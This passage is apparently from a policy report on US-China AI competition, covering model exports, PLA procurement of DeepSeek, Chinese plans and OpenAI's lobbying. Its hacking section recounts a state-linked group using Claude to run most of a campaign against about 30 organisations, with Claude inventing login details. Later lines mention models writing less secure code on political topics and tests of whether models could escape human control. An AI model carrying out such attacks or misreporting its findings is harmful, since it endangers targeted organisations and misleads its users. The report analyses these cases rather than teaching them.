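They also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive jobs in critical infrastructure. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, says in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) that companies will always put a low price ahead of security. Chinese experts quoted in *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, called the inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. They are probably right about the costs, which may be worth paying for a power station but are harder to justify for restaurant listings.

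### Data centres in poorer countries

A data centre gives its supplier more leverage than a downloaded model does, because whoever runs it may be able to raise the price, read the data or cut off the service. Since 2015, China has sold digital infrastructure abroad under the name Digital Silk Road, including wireless networks, internet cables, satellites and "smart city" systems that link cameras and sensors. Chan reports that Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent are expanding their AI cloud services in emerging markets, and that developers from Japan to Africa are building on Chinese models.

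In Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*, Emily Weinstein of the USCC fears a "Huawei model on steroids", in which poorer countries come to rely on Chinese infrastructure that doesn't work with American systems. Chinese companies, she said, can offer both the models and the equipment they run on free or at much lower cost. Her forecast is plausible, but for now, according to CFR, countries around the world start with American platforms and tools. In Abu Dhabi, for example, OpenAI and Microsoft are building a very large data centre with the Emirati company G42.

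Counting Chinese projects is getting harder. A backlash abroad made official links a liability, so Chinese companies now rarely mention them, and Beijing has moved from huge state-backed projects to ones it calls "small yet smart" (CNAS (2025)). A shortage of chips limits what China can sell, because every advanced chip that Huawei sends to a foreign data centre is one that a Chinese laboratory can't use. Users of open-weight models supply their own chips, which may be why Chinese models have spread abroad so much faster than Chinese AI data centres.

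### Rival offers to other governments

In July 2025 China published a plan for governing AI worldwide and proposed a new international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Brazil, Indonesia, Ethiopia and Venezuela, founded it in Shanghai a year later, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years.

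The founding agreement commits the organisation to the UN Charter and to AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair" (Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026)). Few governments would object to those aims, so joining is weak evidence that a member accepts Chinese leadership. The organisation is outside the United Nations, but the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing. He said the next day that a handful of countries or companies can't govern AI (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)). That message appeals to governments with no frontier laboratory of their own, whether or not it comes from China.

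The American offer is mainly commercial. Washington promotes exports of American chips, cloud services and models. It is also assembling a group of countries that would rely less on Chinese technology, through an initiative called Pax Silica. In June 2026 the State Department announced that 35 countries had signed its Declaration on AI Opportunity. That is six more than joined the Chinese body, but signing a declaration is a smaller step than founding an organisation, and neither obliges a country to buy anything.

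American policy weakened this offer. Also in June, the US government put export controls on Anthropic's newest models, which reminded foreign customers that Washington could cut them off. The European Union responded by stressing digital sovereignty, or control over its own technology. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, called such sovereignty "backward and counterproductive". Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department official, expected the controls to push other countries towards Chinese open-weight models, at least on the margin. Omran Sharaf, a UAE official, told Axios that his country wants "strategic autonomy" through work with trusted partners. The UAE hosts American data centres and attended the Pax Silica meeting, so it evidently doesn't take autonomy to mean refusing American technology. Either power will find it hard to dominate governments with this attitude,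 because they are trying to keep two suppliers.

### Does exported technology spread authoritarian rule?

Some American analysts fear that Chinese technology changes the politics of the countries that buy it. CFR's *China's Digital Silk Road* describes China as exporting "political illiberalism" along with its equipment. If so, these sales could also help China gain like-minded governments abroad.

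The pattern of sales fits this fear. *China's Chance to Lead* finds that electoral autocracies, which hold elections that aren't free and fair, are the main recipients in datasets covering smart-city exports, technology aid and Huawei's cloud and e-government contracts. In 2023, Martin Beraja and three other economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy surveillance AI from China, especially in years of unrest. They found no such pattern for AI bought from the United States. The purchases from China also coincided with a decline in the buyers' political institutions.

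The direction of causation is less clear. A government that faces protests may decide to crack down first and then buy cameras. In that case China has supplied a tool that may make the repression more effective, but it hasn't changed the government's values. Matthew Erie and Thomas Streinz dispute the theory of exported authoritarianism in *The Beijing Effect* (2021), but they agree that China shapes how emerging markets govern data by supplying their infrastructure. Price is another possible explanation, since many electoral autocracies are poor and Chinese systems are cheap. Greece, a liberal democracy, has bought Chinese infrastructure too. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare governments that bought Chinese systems with similar governments that faced similar unrest but bought from someone else or bought nothing.

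Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller raise a more basic doubt about whether infrastructure carries political values at all. The doubt seems right for cables and servers, because the same cable can carry a dissident's newspaper or a censor's orders, and local law and officials decide which. It is less convincing for a city-wide network of face-recognition cameras. A democracy can use one to find stolen cars, but the network also makes it much easier for the government to track its opponents, so it matters more who wins the next election. An American or European system with the same functions would be as dangerous.

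Language models are the hardest case for Yoo and Mueller, because developers train the models on what to say. The House chairmen cite independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics, as Bot Mutiny reports. This may be an unintended side effect of training the models to avoid certain subjects. Users can retrain an open-weight model to remove such behavior, but only if they know about it.

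## Evidence on Chinese military and cyber use of AI

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), are trying out some of the same open-weight models that American companies use. PLA leaders describe military modernisation in three overlapping stages. Mechanisation supplied vehicles and machinery, informatisation connects units through networks and sensors, and "intelligentisation" adds AI to make sense of the data. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the PLA considers intelligentisation essential to its most ambitious goal, which is to match or exceed American military power by mid-century.

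PLA doctrine holds that success in any kind of combat depends on having better information than the enemy. Chinese planners therefore aim to paralyse an opponent by striking its communications, sensors and command posts, which they call system destruction warfare. The Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025), the Pentagon's annual report to Congress, describes a newer "core operational concept" called multi-domain precision warfare. A network would gather data from every branch of China's armed forces, AI would search the data for weak points in American forces, and commanders would quickly direct whichever units could strike those points.

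The PLA also wants AI advice because its leaders don't fully trust their officers' judgement, according to *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026). Software could help inexperienced officers make better decisions, but they may also be less able to tell when it is wrong.

Some Chinese researchers expect AI to make military planning far faster. A team at Xi'an Technological University wrote in 2025 that its DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that the same job would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this claim. Even if it is true, the system could still be wrong about how the enemy will behave.

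### What the PLA tries to buy

The PLA publishes many of its purchasing notices online, partly to attract new suppliers. Much of the research on these notices comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. CSET's early study *Harnessed Lightning* found 343 contracts for AI-related equipment in a sample of more than 66,000 procurement records from 2020.

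McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, examined 2,857 notices announcing the winners of AI-related contracts in 2023 and 2024. At least 1,560 organisations won contracts. The 2,090 notices that gave a price totalled $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each. China spends several hundred billion dollars a year on its military, so either it spent very little on AI or it kept most of that spending secret. The number of awards grew from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024.

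Among the 338 suppliers with at least two contracts, state-owned companies won the most money, $242.9 million, at an average of about $747,000 per contract. Companies that reported no state ownership won the most contracts, 764, but these averaged only $170,000. The most successful of them, iFlytek Digital, won 20, including one for a speech translation system and one for decision-support software.

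Probasco and colleagues studied an earlier stage of the process, using more than 9,000 requests for bids from the same two years. They had an OpenAI model pick out and translate the AI-related requests, then reviewed a large subset themselves. Many requests were for ways to find ships and submarines or combine data from different sensors. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another wanted a deepfake system that could swap faces in videos and draw on material in at least ten languages. Others wanted number-plate readers, weather forecasts and cameras for guarding bases. None of the requests was for a major weapons system.

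The figure of 9,000 is a loose measure of military AI because it includes projects that only collect data that AI might use later, and it leaves out everything classified. Requests show only what units want, and awards show only what suppliers have promised to provide. Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether the projects produced working systems or whether the PLA adopted them. Most projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was experimenting and expected some to fail.

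### DeepSeek in Chinese military tenders

By 2025 PLA units were asking for commercial language models by name. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of notices, posted over six months, that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. The website that carried them posts about 25,000 notices a day. Reuters saw a dozen tenders that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen.

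These requests covered both office work and combat. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes one request for a DeepSeek system that would translate documents, answer questions and analyse flight paths. Other units wanted DeepSeek to help command groups of unmanned vehicles, produce propaganda, or simulate attacks on a network used for cyber training.

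Private companies won most of the DeepSeek contracts that Jamestown found. One of the biggest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, an IT company with 266 employees. In February 2026 the PLA banned the company from military contracts for a year because it submitted falsified bidding documents. This offence is common in PLA procurement, according to *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026). Winning a contract is therefore weak evidence that a supplier can deliver.

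Chinese military researchers cited by the Jamestown Foundation have doubts about DeepSeek's models. They found that R1 is too large to run on small unmanned vehicles, and that V3 reasons less deeply and sometimes assigns targets too aggressively. They also criticised tests for using samples too small to support firm conclusions. Supporters include aircraft designers and researchers at the National University of Defense Technology, who value DeepSeek because it needs less compute and runs on Chinese chips.

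The PLA also still requests American chips. In May 2025 one of its laboratories asked for 16 Nvidia H100s, which the US bans from sale to China, to use with DeepSeek and Qwen models. Sixteen chips are enough to run or adapt an existing model, but far too few to train a frontier one. The PLA thus seems to depend on commercial laboratories for its best models, and McFaul and Bresnick conclude that chip controls on those laboratories will eventually hold back the military as well. Their conclusion is plausible for future models, but the PLA can keep using the open-weight models it already has. Nvidia, which has an interest in selling to China, told Reuters that China has more than enough domestic chips for all its military uses.

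### Civilian technology in the two armed forces

China's policy of "military-civil fusion" is supposed to give the PLA quick access to civilian inventions. In ChinAI, Ding cites a forthcoming paper that finds China significantly behind the United States in how efficiently it shares technologies, facilities and personnel between military and industrial work. Ding therefore disagrees with the many Americans who assume that China's policy works better than anything the United States has. Ding also thinks the American military probably leads the world in using private companies to adopt cloud computing.

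The CSET data are only weak evidence against this. Companies without declared state ownership won 61 per cent of the contracts they bid for, compared with 63 per cent for state-owned companies, which suggests that outsiders can compete. But these percentages cover only suppliers that had won at least two contracts. More than 2,200 other bidders won nothing, and the notices named at most the three most competitive bidders for each contract. Many tenders also require a company to have operated for at least three years, which shuts out new ones. McFaul and colleagues have good evidence that the PLA buys from many civilian companies, but unlike Ding, they don't compare the PLA with the American military.

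### What American officials report

American intelligence agencies have access to secret evidence that academics can't see, but they publish little of it. In its latest report, from December 2025, the Pentagon wrote that China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. The options it describes are an invasion, a bombardment and a blockade, none of which requires frontier AI.

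The report's claims about language models are more cautious. Passages quoted in DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025) list possible uses, such as writing code for cyber operations, answering commanders' questions and tailoring propaganda. They describe the PLA's links with companies as "an opportunity to incorporate" recent advances, which is weaker than saying the PLA has incorporated them. The report mainly covers 2024, before DeepSeek released R1.

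In a March 2026 assessment, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence called China "the most capable competitor" to the United States in AI, as Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) reports. The assessment also warned that AI had already influenced targeting in recent conflicts, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won’t Be Won by the Best Model*. These conflicts show AI is useful in war, but the PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so nobody knows how well it would use AI in one.

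A month later, a three-star general told a House subcommittee that China was rapidly developing forces that could let it seize Taiwan. The Washington Times (2026) reported that this build-up was continuing even though Xi had purged senior officers, including operational commanders. A purge may disrupt reorganisation more than equipment purchases, since new commanders have to learn their jobs before they can change how their units work.

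### Hacking with AI

The best-documented use of AI by Chinese state-linked groups is in hacking. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to hack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people made a few important decisions in each operation.

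Some security researchers doubted that the attack was as autonomous as this suggests. They noted that the hackers had relied largely on common tools, and they criticised Anthropic for not publishing technical traces that others could check. The AI's share of the work is also hard to interpret, because an AI can carry out thousands of routine steps while people choose the targets and design the operation. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude had sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret. The campaign is good evidence that AI can let a small team attack many organisations at once, but it resulted in only a modest number of break-ins.

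The hackers used an American model, so China didn't need to lead in AI to benefit from it. Chinese military researchers have also used OpenAI and Anthropic models to help train AI for defence, Baptista (2026) reported in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*. Anthropic could watch the hackers and close their accounts, but no company can do this to people running a downloaded open-weight model. Outsiders may therefore learn less about such attacks as Chinese models improve.

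The Chinese hacking that most worries the Pentagon doesn't seem to have needed frontier AI. In the Volt Typhoon campaign, hackers hid inside American critical infrastructure, where the Pentagon believes they could disrupt military operations during a conflict. Microsoft has traced the group's activity to 2021, before language models could do much hacking. AI could help such a group get into more places at once. But during a large Chinese exercise around Taiwan in October 2024, Chinese cyber operations reportedly failed to penetrate the Taiwanese military's internet systems, according to the Pentagon. That was only one exercise, and China may save its best tools for a war.

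Defenders can use the same models. Anthropic says that the developers of the Firefox browser, with access to Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Ding is not convinced that AI helps attackers more than defenders. He sees some validity in the fear that Beijing would get early access to a Chinese equivalent of Mythos, because Chinese rules on software flaws might require developers to report what they find to the government. But the rules are unclear about who must report, and Ding cites a study that casts doubt on whether the responsible ministry could handle so many reports.

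### Can armies field new AI in weeks?

Anthropic's claim that a country could field a new military AI ability "in weeks, not years" relies on a discussion of Ukraine, where the cycle of developing and testing weapons has shrunk to weeks. Ding replies that AI in drones is overhyped and that many problems must be solved before AI drones can work on a large scale.

Both can be right, because updating a weapon is much easier than introducing one. Ukrainian engineers can change a drone's software within weeks to get around Russian jamming because Ukraine already has the factories, trained pilots and reports from the front. But for most of the war, people have flown the drones, and AI has done narrower jobs, such as keeping a drone on its target after jamming cuts the pilot's link.

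American experience is similar. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a website meant to give millions of staff access to commercial AI, starting with Google's Gemini. Within weeks it announced that xAI's models would follow in early 2026. A chatbot for office work can evidently reach a whole military quickly, although many users had questions and the first reviews were mixed. Graylin found that approval for classified work can take a year or more. Drones take longer still. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme meant to field thousands of autonomous drones quickly, and allowed up to two years for it.

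DeepSeek's record in China gives another estimate of the time between a model's release and its military use. The state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled a DeepSeek-powered military vehicle in February 2025, weeks after R1's release, but unveiling a vehicle is much easier than equipping an army with it. In March, a PLA unit in Anhui province asked for the DeepSeek-compatible cyber training system. If the unit had signed a contract at once and the supplier had needed the usual three to six months, the system would have arrived between June and September, five to eight months after R1's release. Testing it and training people to use it would have added more time.

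China may still be faster than the United States at this kind of experiment. In Hvylya's *China’s Defense AI Experiments Move Faster Than the Pentagon Can Procure*, the CSET researchers say American military purchasing has long moved at a "glacial pace". But the evidence supports adoption within "weeks" only where a military can put a new model into software it already uses, as in hacking or translation. A lead of a few months could matter there, but for drone swarms or new ways of commanding an army, how quickly a military absorbs the technology probably matters more.

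### What would count as a decisive effect

A decisive military use of AI would give China an important new capability that an opponent couldn't stop or recover from in time. The PLA's interest in submarines matters most because reliably tracking American missile submarines would be a large step towards escaping nuclear retaliation.

| Possible effect | What would be strong evidence | What is publicly known |
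|---|---|---|
| Finding American submarines | Repeated tracking of submarines that are trying to hide | Requests for sonar software and ocean data |
| Commanding drone swarms | Large swarms that succeed despite jamming and air defences | Tenders, patents and research papers |
| Disabling infrastructure | Long, widespread failures that defenders can't repair | Hidden access, apparently gained without frontier AI |
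| Making faster decisions | Repeated wins over a capable opponent in realistic exercises | Researchers' accounts of their own simulations |

None of the procurement studies, official assessments or reported hacking campaigns contains strong evidence of this kind. For submarines, the lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because China would hide a breakthrough in detecting them and the US Navy would be unlikely to disclose that its submarines could be found. A successful attack on infrastructure would be much harder to conceal, because millions of people would notice a power outage.

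## What Chinese policy documents and developers say they want

The PLA's tenders are poor evidence of why China wants advanced AI, because software that finds submarines is useful both to a government planning a war and to one that fears an attack. Plans, speeches and developers' statements are more direct evidence, although Chinese developers can't publish everything they think.

### Plans and targets

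In the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), China's cabinet, the State Council, called for Chinese AI to keep pace with the world's most advanced by 2020 and lead in some areas by 2025. It wanted China to be "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The cabinet also wanted a "first-mover advantage" and the "commanding heights" of the technology, and expected AI to strengthen national defence.

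The cabinet also wrote that the major developed countries were already treating AI as a strategy for competitiveness and security, and conceded that China lacked high-end chips, original theory and enough top researchers. Wanting to lead is different from wanting to dictate to others, though an American reader could easily take the cabinet's language for a bid for dominance. Trump's call in 2025 for "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance is at least as strong, and few Americans would read it as a plan to subjugate China.

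The plan is more explicit about power inside China. The cabinet wrote that AI could "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and so help maintain social stability. Party leaders discussed control of the internet in November 2025. In the introduction to its translation of Xinhua's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025), CSET noted that Xi seemed to regard AI more as a help to party control than as a threat to it. That is a good reason not to want such a government to lead in AI, but it isn't evidence that Beijing plans to govern anyone else.

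DigiChina's *China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI*, written by analysts who translated the 2017 plan, described it as "packed with vagaries and grandiose ambitions" but also containing real signals. One target was for core AI industries to exceed 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) by 2030. Xi said in July 2026 that the core industries of the "intelligent economy" had already passed that figure. If the two categories are the same, China reached the target four years early, though officials can also reach such a target by widening the category.

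Technical targets are harder to interpret loosely. Chan recounts that in 2014 China planned to become a global leader in every major part of the chip industry by 2030. Twelve years later, a Shenzhen laboratory had reportedly built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, but commercial use was probably still years away. Generous funding doesn't guarantee results either. The research firm Trivium China (2025) expected overenthusiastic local officials to back local AI companies with little regard for their prospects.

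The State Council's AI Plus guidelines (2025) set deadlines for adoption, with AI-equipped devices and agents to reach a "penetration rate" above 70 per cent by 2027 and above 90 per cent by 2030. The guidelines call for AI in everything from crop breeding to care for the elderly, and describe AI as an "international public good". But they also call for new model architectures and breakthroughs in "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters.

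### Xi at home and abroad

The emphasis in accounts of Xi's remarks changes with the audience. In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's top leadership group, held its first study session on AI since 2018. In Xinhua's official English account, *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025), Xi told officials to "prioritize practical application". Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, translated the full readout, in which Xi also talked about how to "seize the initiative and gain the advantage" in AI. CSET's introduction to its translation of Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) uses "superiority" instead of "advantage", which sounds much more aggressive.

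Specialists disagreed about what the session meant. One contributor to DigiChina's *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI* concluded that it was "game on for AI supremacy". Helen Toner of CSET thought the readout was much like earlier party statements, and noted that it didn't mention generative AI or large language models. That omission is only weak evidence against the idea that Xi expected superintelligence soon, because a readout is a short summary in party jargon, and ChinaTalk calls it one of "precious few" direct statements by Xi on AI.

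Fifteen months later, in a speech to foreign governments in Shanghai, *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话* (习, 2026), Xi said that AI must always stay under human control and that its development should be a symphony of global cooperation, not one country's solo. He also urged governments to oppose anyone who stretches the idea of national security in AI or puts their own security above that of others. This looks like a reference to American chip controls, which a country short of chips would oppose whether it hoped to share AI or to lead in it.

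In *Shooting the Suns*, Bequelin (2026) traces China's attitude to AI to the role of science in rescuing the country from foreign aggression and internal collapse. He thinks talk of a "race" obscures this history. The same history would give Beijing a reason to want advanced AI even without an American rival.

### One race or several

Chan argues in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* that most Chinese developers are trying to make models cheaper to run, get more people using them and put them into machines, rather than competing to build the most capable model. In testimony, Chan said that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI".

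To make their models more efficient, Chinese laboratories rely heavily on mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of a model's parameters for each token, and on quantization, which stores the parameters less precisely to save memory. American laboratories also work on efficiency, but Chan says it is more central for Chinese ones because they have less compute. Local governments have helped set up laboratories where people operate robots to produce training data, and robotics is a key target of a new $138 billion national venture fund.

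Chan attributes this pattern partly to the state's priorities and partly to a shortage of chips and money. If the shortage is the main cause, Chinese developers would train bigger models as soon as they could, whereas extra chips would mostly mean more AI in factories if Beijing prefers that to building frontier models.

There is some evidence that Chinese leaders also want to build frontier AI. Their latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through American-led export controls, especially on chips, and Geopolitical Monitor describes a "whole nation" strategy to catch up with the United States in technology. The chip programme alone doesn't prove that they want frontier AI, because factories and hospitals need chips too. The request for very large computing clusters is better evidence, because training a frontier model requires huge numbers of closely connected chips,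 while developers can answer users from many scattered data centres.

However, adoption can't be just a fallback from building frontier models, because it was already a large part of the 2017 plan, five years before Washington restricted advanced AI chips. Beijing probably wants both adoption and frontier models, and sets most of its targets for adoption because it can make the most difference there. Even if it wants the best models, that is very different from planning to use superintelligence to subdue its rivals, as the strongest version of the fear requires.

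### What developers say

Some developers are more ambitious than their government. Brookings names Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, and Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, as exceptions who talk about AGI. Such talk attracts investors and engineers in China, as it does in California, so it may overstate what the two men expect to build.

The developers' complaints about chips are harder to dismiss because they admit a weakness. Liang told the Chinese news site 36Kr in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. Tang Jie of Z.ai was also pessimistic about the gap with American models. Both executives may also be hoping for help from Beijing.

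DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu was much less guarded in a September 2026 blog post, which *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates in part. Liu writes kernels, the low-level code that makes chips run a model quickly, and he expected AI to write them as well as he could within six months to a year. He carried on because he thought other companies would develop their models anyway and end his career just the same.

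Liu thought society might move either towards communism, with much higher living standards, or towards the world of the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, in which a few technology companies keep the best AI for a tiny minority. He didn't trust OpenAI or Anthropic to share theirs, and wrote that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. He had stayed at DeepSeek because it gives its models away.

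Liu's post got more than 100,000 views in two days, according to *中 딥시크 개발자 "엔트로픽 AI 장악은 히틀러가 원폭 선점하는 격* (박, 2026), and the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color covered it in *Un ingeniero de la china DeepSeek alerta contra la concentración* (2026). Liu wrote the next day that this was only his personal view and that he hadn't set out to write about Anthropic. Zhang, who calls the Hitler comparison abhorrent, found overwhelming support for Liu on Chinese technology forums.

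Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fears an authoritarian government having the best AI, while Liu fears an American company having it. Both keep building AI, but Amodei wants to limit China's access to chips and Liu wants everyone to have the models. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, enmity like this makes every team less careful.

Liu was probably sincere, as he had little to gain from announcing that his own skills would soon be obsolete. But he doesn't decide what DeepSeek releases or what Beijing does with it, and nobody can tell how many of his colleagues disagree. He broke off his description of communism because he worried about the censors, but his attack on Anthropic stayed online and the state-owned outlet Yicai covered it sympathetically. A post in favour of American chip controls would probably have fared worse. Not all Chinese companies share Liu's commitment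 to openness. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Alibaba has kept the more powerful version of its latest flagship model closed.

### Suspicion of American motives

Chinese state media often treat American positions on AI as attempts to hold China back. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), published in Science and Technology Daily, called Anthropic's paper *2028* "inexplicably ill-timed" and said Anthropic should have advocated dialogue.

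In September 2026 Amodei urged AI companies to slow down, while House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China. The state-run Global Times quoted experts who said both men wanted the same thing. In Qi (2026), *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua predicted that no company would really slow down, because each wanted only its rivals to do so. Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the warnings about runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments hadn't yet given them an overwhelming lead.

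They have a point, because Amodei also asked for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, both aimed at China. But a company can fear both runaway AI and China. Qi quotes no Chinese expert who takes the danger seriously, so the article is better evidence of the official line than of the range of Chinese opinion.

Chinese engineers were suspicious in less public settings too. After Amodei wrote about DeepSeek, Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible* reported reactions from WeChat groups of engineers, product managers and investors. Many thought Amodei wasn't entirely wrong but had conveniently left out important facts. One engineer complained that the heads of several American AI companies were all calling for restrictions on China. Some comments under Liu's post in 2026 were much harsher, calling Anthropic "techno-fascist".

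Zhang thinks Chinese observers often misjudge what drives Americans. At a conference in Seoul, Zhang explained Amodei's reasoning to a Chinese attendee with years of experience around AI. Amodei reasons that democracy is better than authoritarianism and that AI could bring enormous power, so democracies should make sure they dominate it. The attendee found this almost too simple to believe. Zhang writes that analysts in Beijing study company accounts and opinion polls for signs of a coordinated plot, and often miss how sincerely Americans hold such beliefs and how much they quarrel among themselves.

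Liberal intellectuals can make the same mistake. Lu's *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?* analyses an essay that presents DeepSeek as a challenge to monopolistic American technology. The essay appeared in Beijing Cultural Review, an influential platform for liberal intellectuals. Ding, who published Lu's analysis, found the essay's comparisons crude. Ding has also written about a "misperception spiral", in which the American and Chinese governments each grow more hostile even if neither has changed its aims.

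### Chinese views on safety

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety from accidents and security against deliberate harm, as CSET's translators explain in a note to the AI Plus guidelines. An official who promises AI *anquan* may mean protection from runaway systems, foreign hackers or politically unwelcome answers. China Media Project therefore has reason to doubt that Chinese and Western views are converging. It cites a safety pledge by DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and other companies as a case of "imagined convergence".

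Developers' actions in late 2026 are better evidence of what they want than the pledge is. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026, which found that only 3.6 per cent (about 31) came with a safety report from the developer. Since then, Tencent has published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that includes outside tests for extreme risks. DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether V4 Pro could escape human control, and Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro. A safety laboratory in Shanghai tested five leading open-weight models and found the basic building blocks of a loss of control already present.

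Officials seem to be more worried than state media suggest. In the same month that the Global Times experts dismissed talk of runaway AI, the government added loss of control to the risks in its AI Safety Governance Framework. Thorbecke argues that a party obsessed with control has little reason to let AI escape it. This gives Beijing a reason to be cautious even if it doesn't trust the United States, although a government could be careful with its AI and still use it against others.

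Tang Jie has also said that recursive self-improvement will require international cooperation to keep the world safe. Z.ai is months behind the leading laboratories and would gain from any agreement that slowed them, so it gives up little by making this appeal. But the company has also accepted some restraint by reviewing the security of GLM-5.3 before releasing its weights in stages.

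## How OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and others have argued from the China threat

Z.ai would gain from the cooperation that Tang recommends, and American companies also tend to recommend policies toward China that suit their business. OpenAI has cited the Chinese threat when asking to train on copyrighted work, Meta when defending free models, and Nvidia when asking to sell chips to China.

### OpenAI's requests to Washington

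Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set out the company's basic argument in the Washington Post on 25 July 2024. He wrote that either the United States and its allies would build AI that spread its benefits widely, or authoritarian governments would use AI to "cement and expand their power", with "no third option". He warned that authoritarian governments that led in AI could force companies to share user data and could build new cyberweapons (Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms*). He asked for stronger security, many more data centres and power plants, a clear policy on exports and foreign investment, and new international bodies to set norms.

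But there is a third option if catching up is easy, as it is in four of the eight worlds Sullivan and Feldman describe. Both countries would then have advanced AI, and neither would control the other. Critics at the time objected more to what Altman left out. In the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed*, the head of that safety group agreed with him about cybersecurity and export controls but called those measures insufficient. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* said the op-ed had an undertone that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself. Altman had told the Senate in May 2023 that the government should license powerful models, but licensing was not among his four requests in 2024.

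OpenAI made its argument about China more specific on 13 March 2025, seven weeks after DeepSeek released R1. Its head of global affairs, Christopher Lehane, sent the White House 15 pages in response to a call for suggestions for the AI Action Plan. Lehane (2025) wrote that the CCP was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing", although he judged R1 to be at best equal to several American models. He attached a claim about China to almost every request.

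| Subject | Claim about China | Request |
|---|---|---|
| State laws | States can enforce their laws more easily against American developers than Chinese ones | Exempt companies that join a voluntary federal scheme from state rules on frontier model security |
| Copyright | Chinese developers will train on everything, whatever the law says | Keep training on copyrighted work legal as fair use |
| Exports | China will press countries that need infrastructure money to adopt systems like DeepSeek's | Let more countries buy American chips without caps, and keep strict controls on China |
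| Energy and data centres | Investors' money will go to Chinese-backed projects if America is slow | Tax credits, loans, purchase guarantees, faster permits and priority orders for turbines and transformers |
| Chinese technology | Beijing could compel DeepSeek to hand over data or sabotage its models | Coordinate global bans on Huawei chips, and keep risky Chinese models out of trusted countries' data centres |

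Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* objected that OpenAI and Meta were using DeepSeek to justify policies they had wanted before DeepSeek became well known. Their earlier support for these policies is a good reason to doubt that DeepSeek changed their minds, but the policies could still be sensible.

Lehane counted 781 AI-related state bills introduced that year, but most bills never pass, and many of these had nothing to do with frontier models. He was right that California can't do much to a Chinese laboratory that publishes its weights. But he didn't estimate how much state laws would slow American developers, so the delay can't be compared with a lead of several months. Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, also noted that OpenAI was offering the government tests that leading companies had already agreed to under Biden. The companies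 would have gained an exemption while offering little new in return.

OpenAI asked for tougher export controls on China and a bigger market everywhere else. Lehane described the world outside China and its allies as a "Total Addressable Market", a phrase that start-ups use when pitching to investors. Countries would qualify for uncapped chips by committing to "democratic AI principles", which Lehane defined only loosely. Two months later OpenAI announced its part in the Abu Dhabi data centre, although the United Arab Emirates is not a democracy. The project may still make strategic sense as a way to keep the Emirates from buying Chinese equipment.

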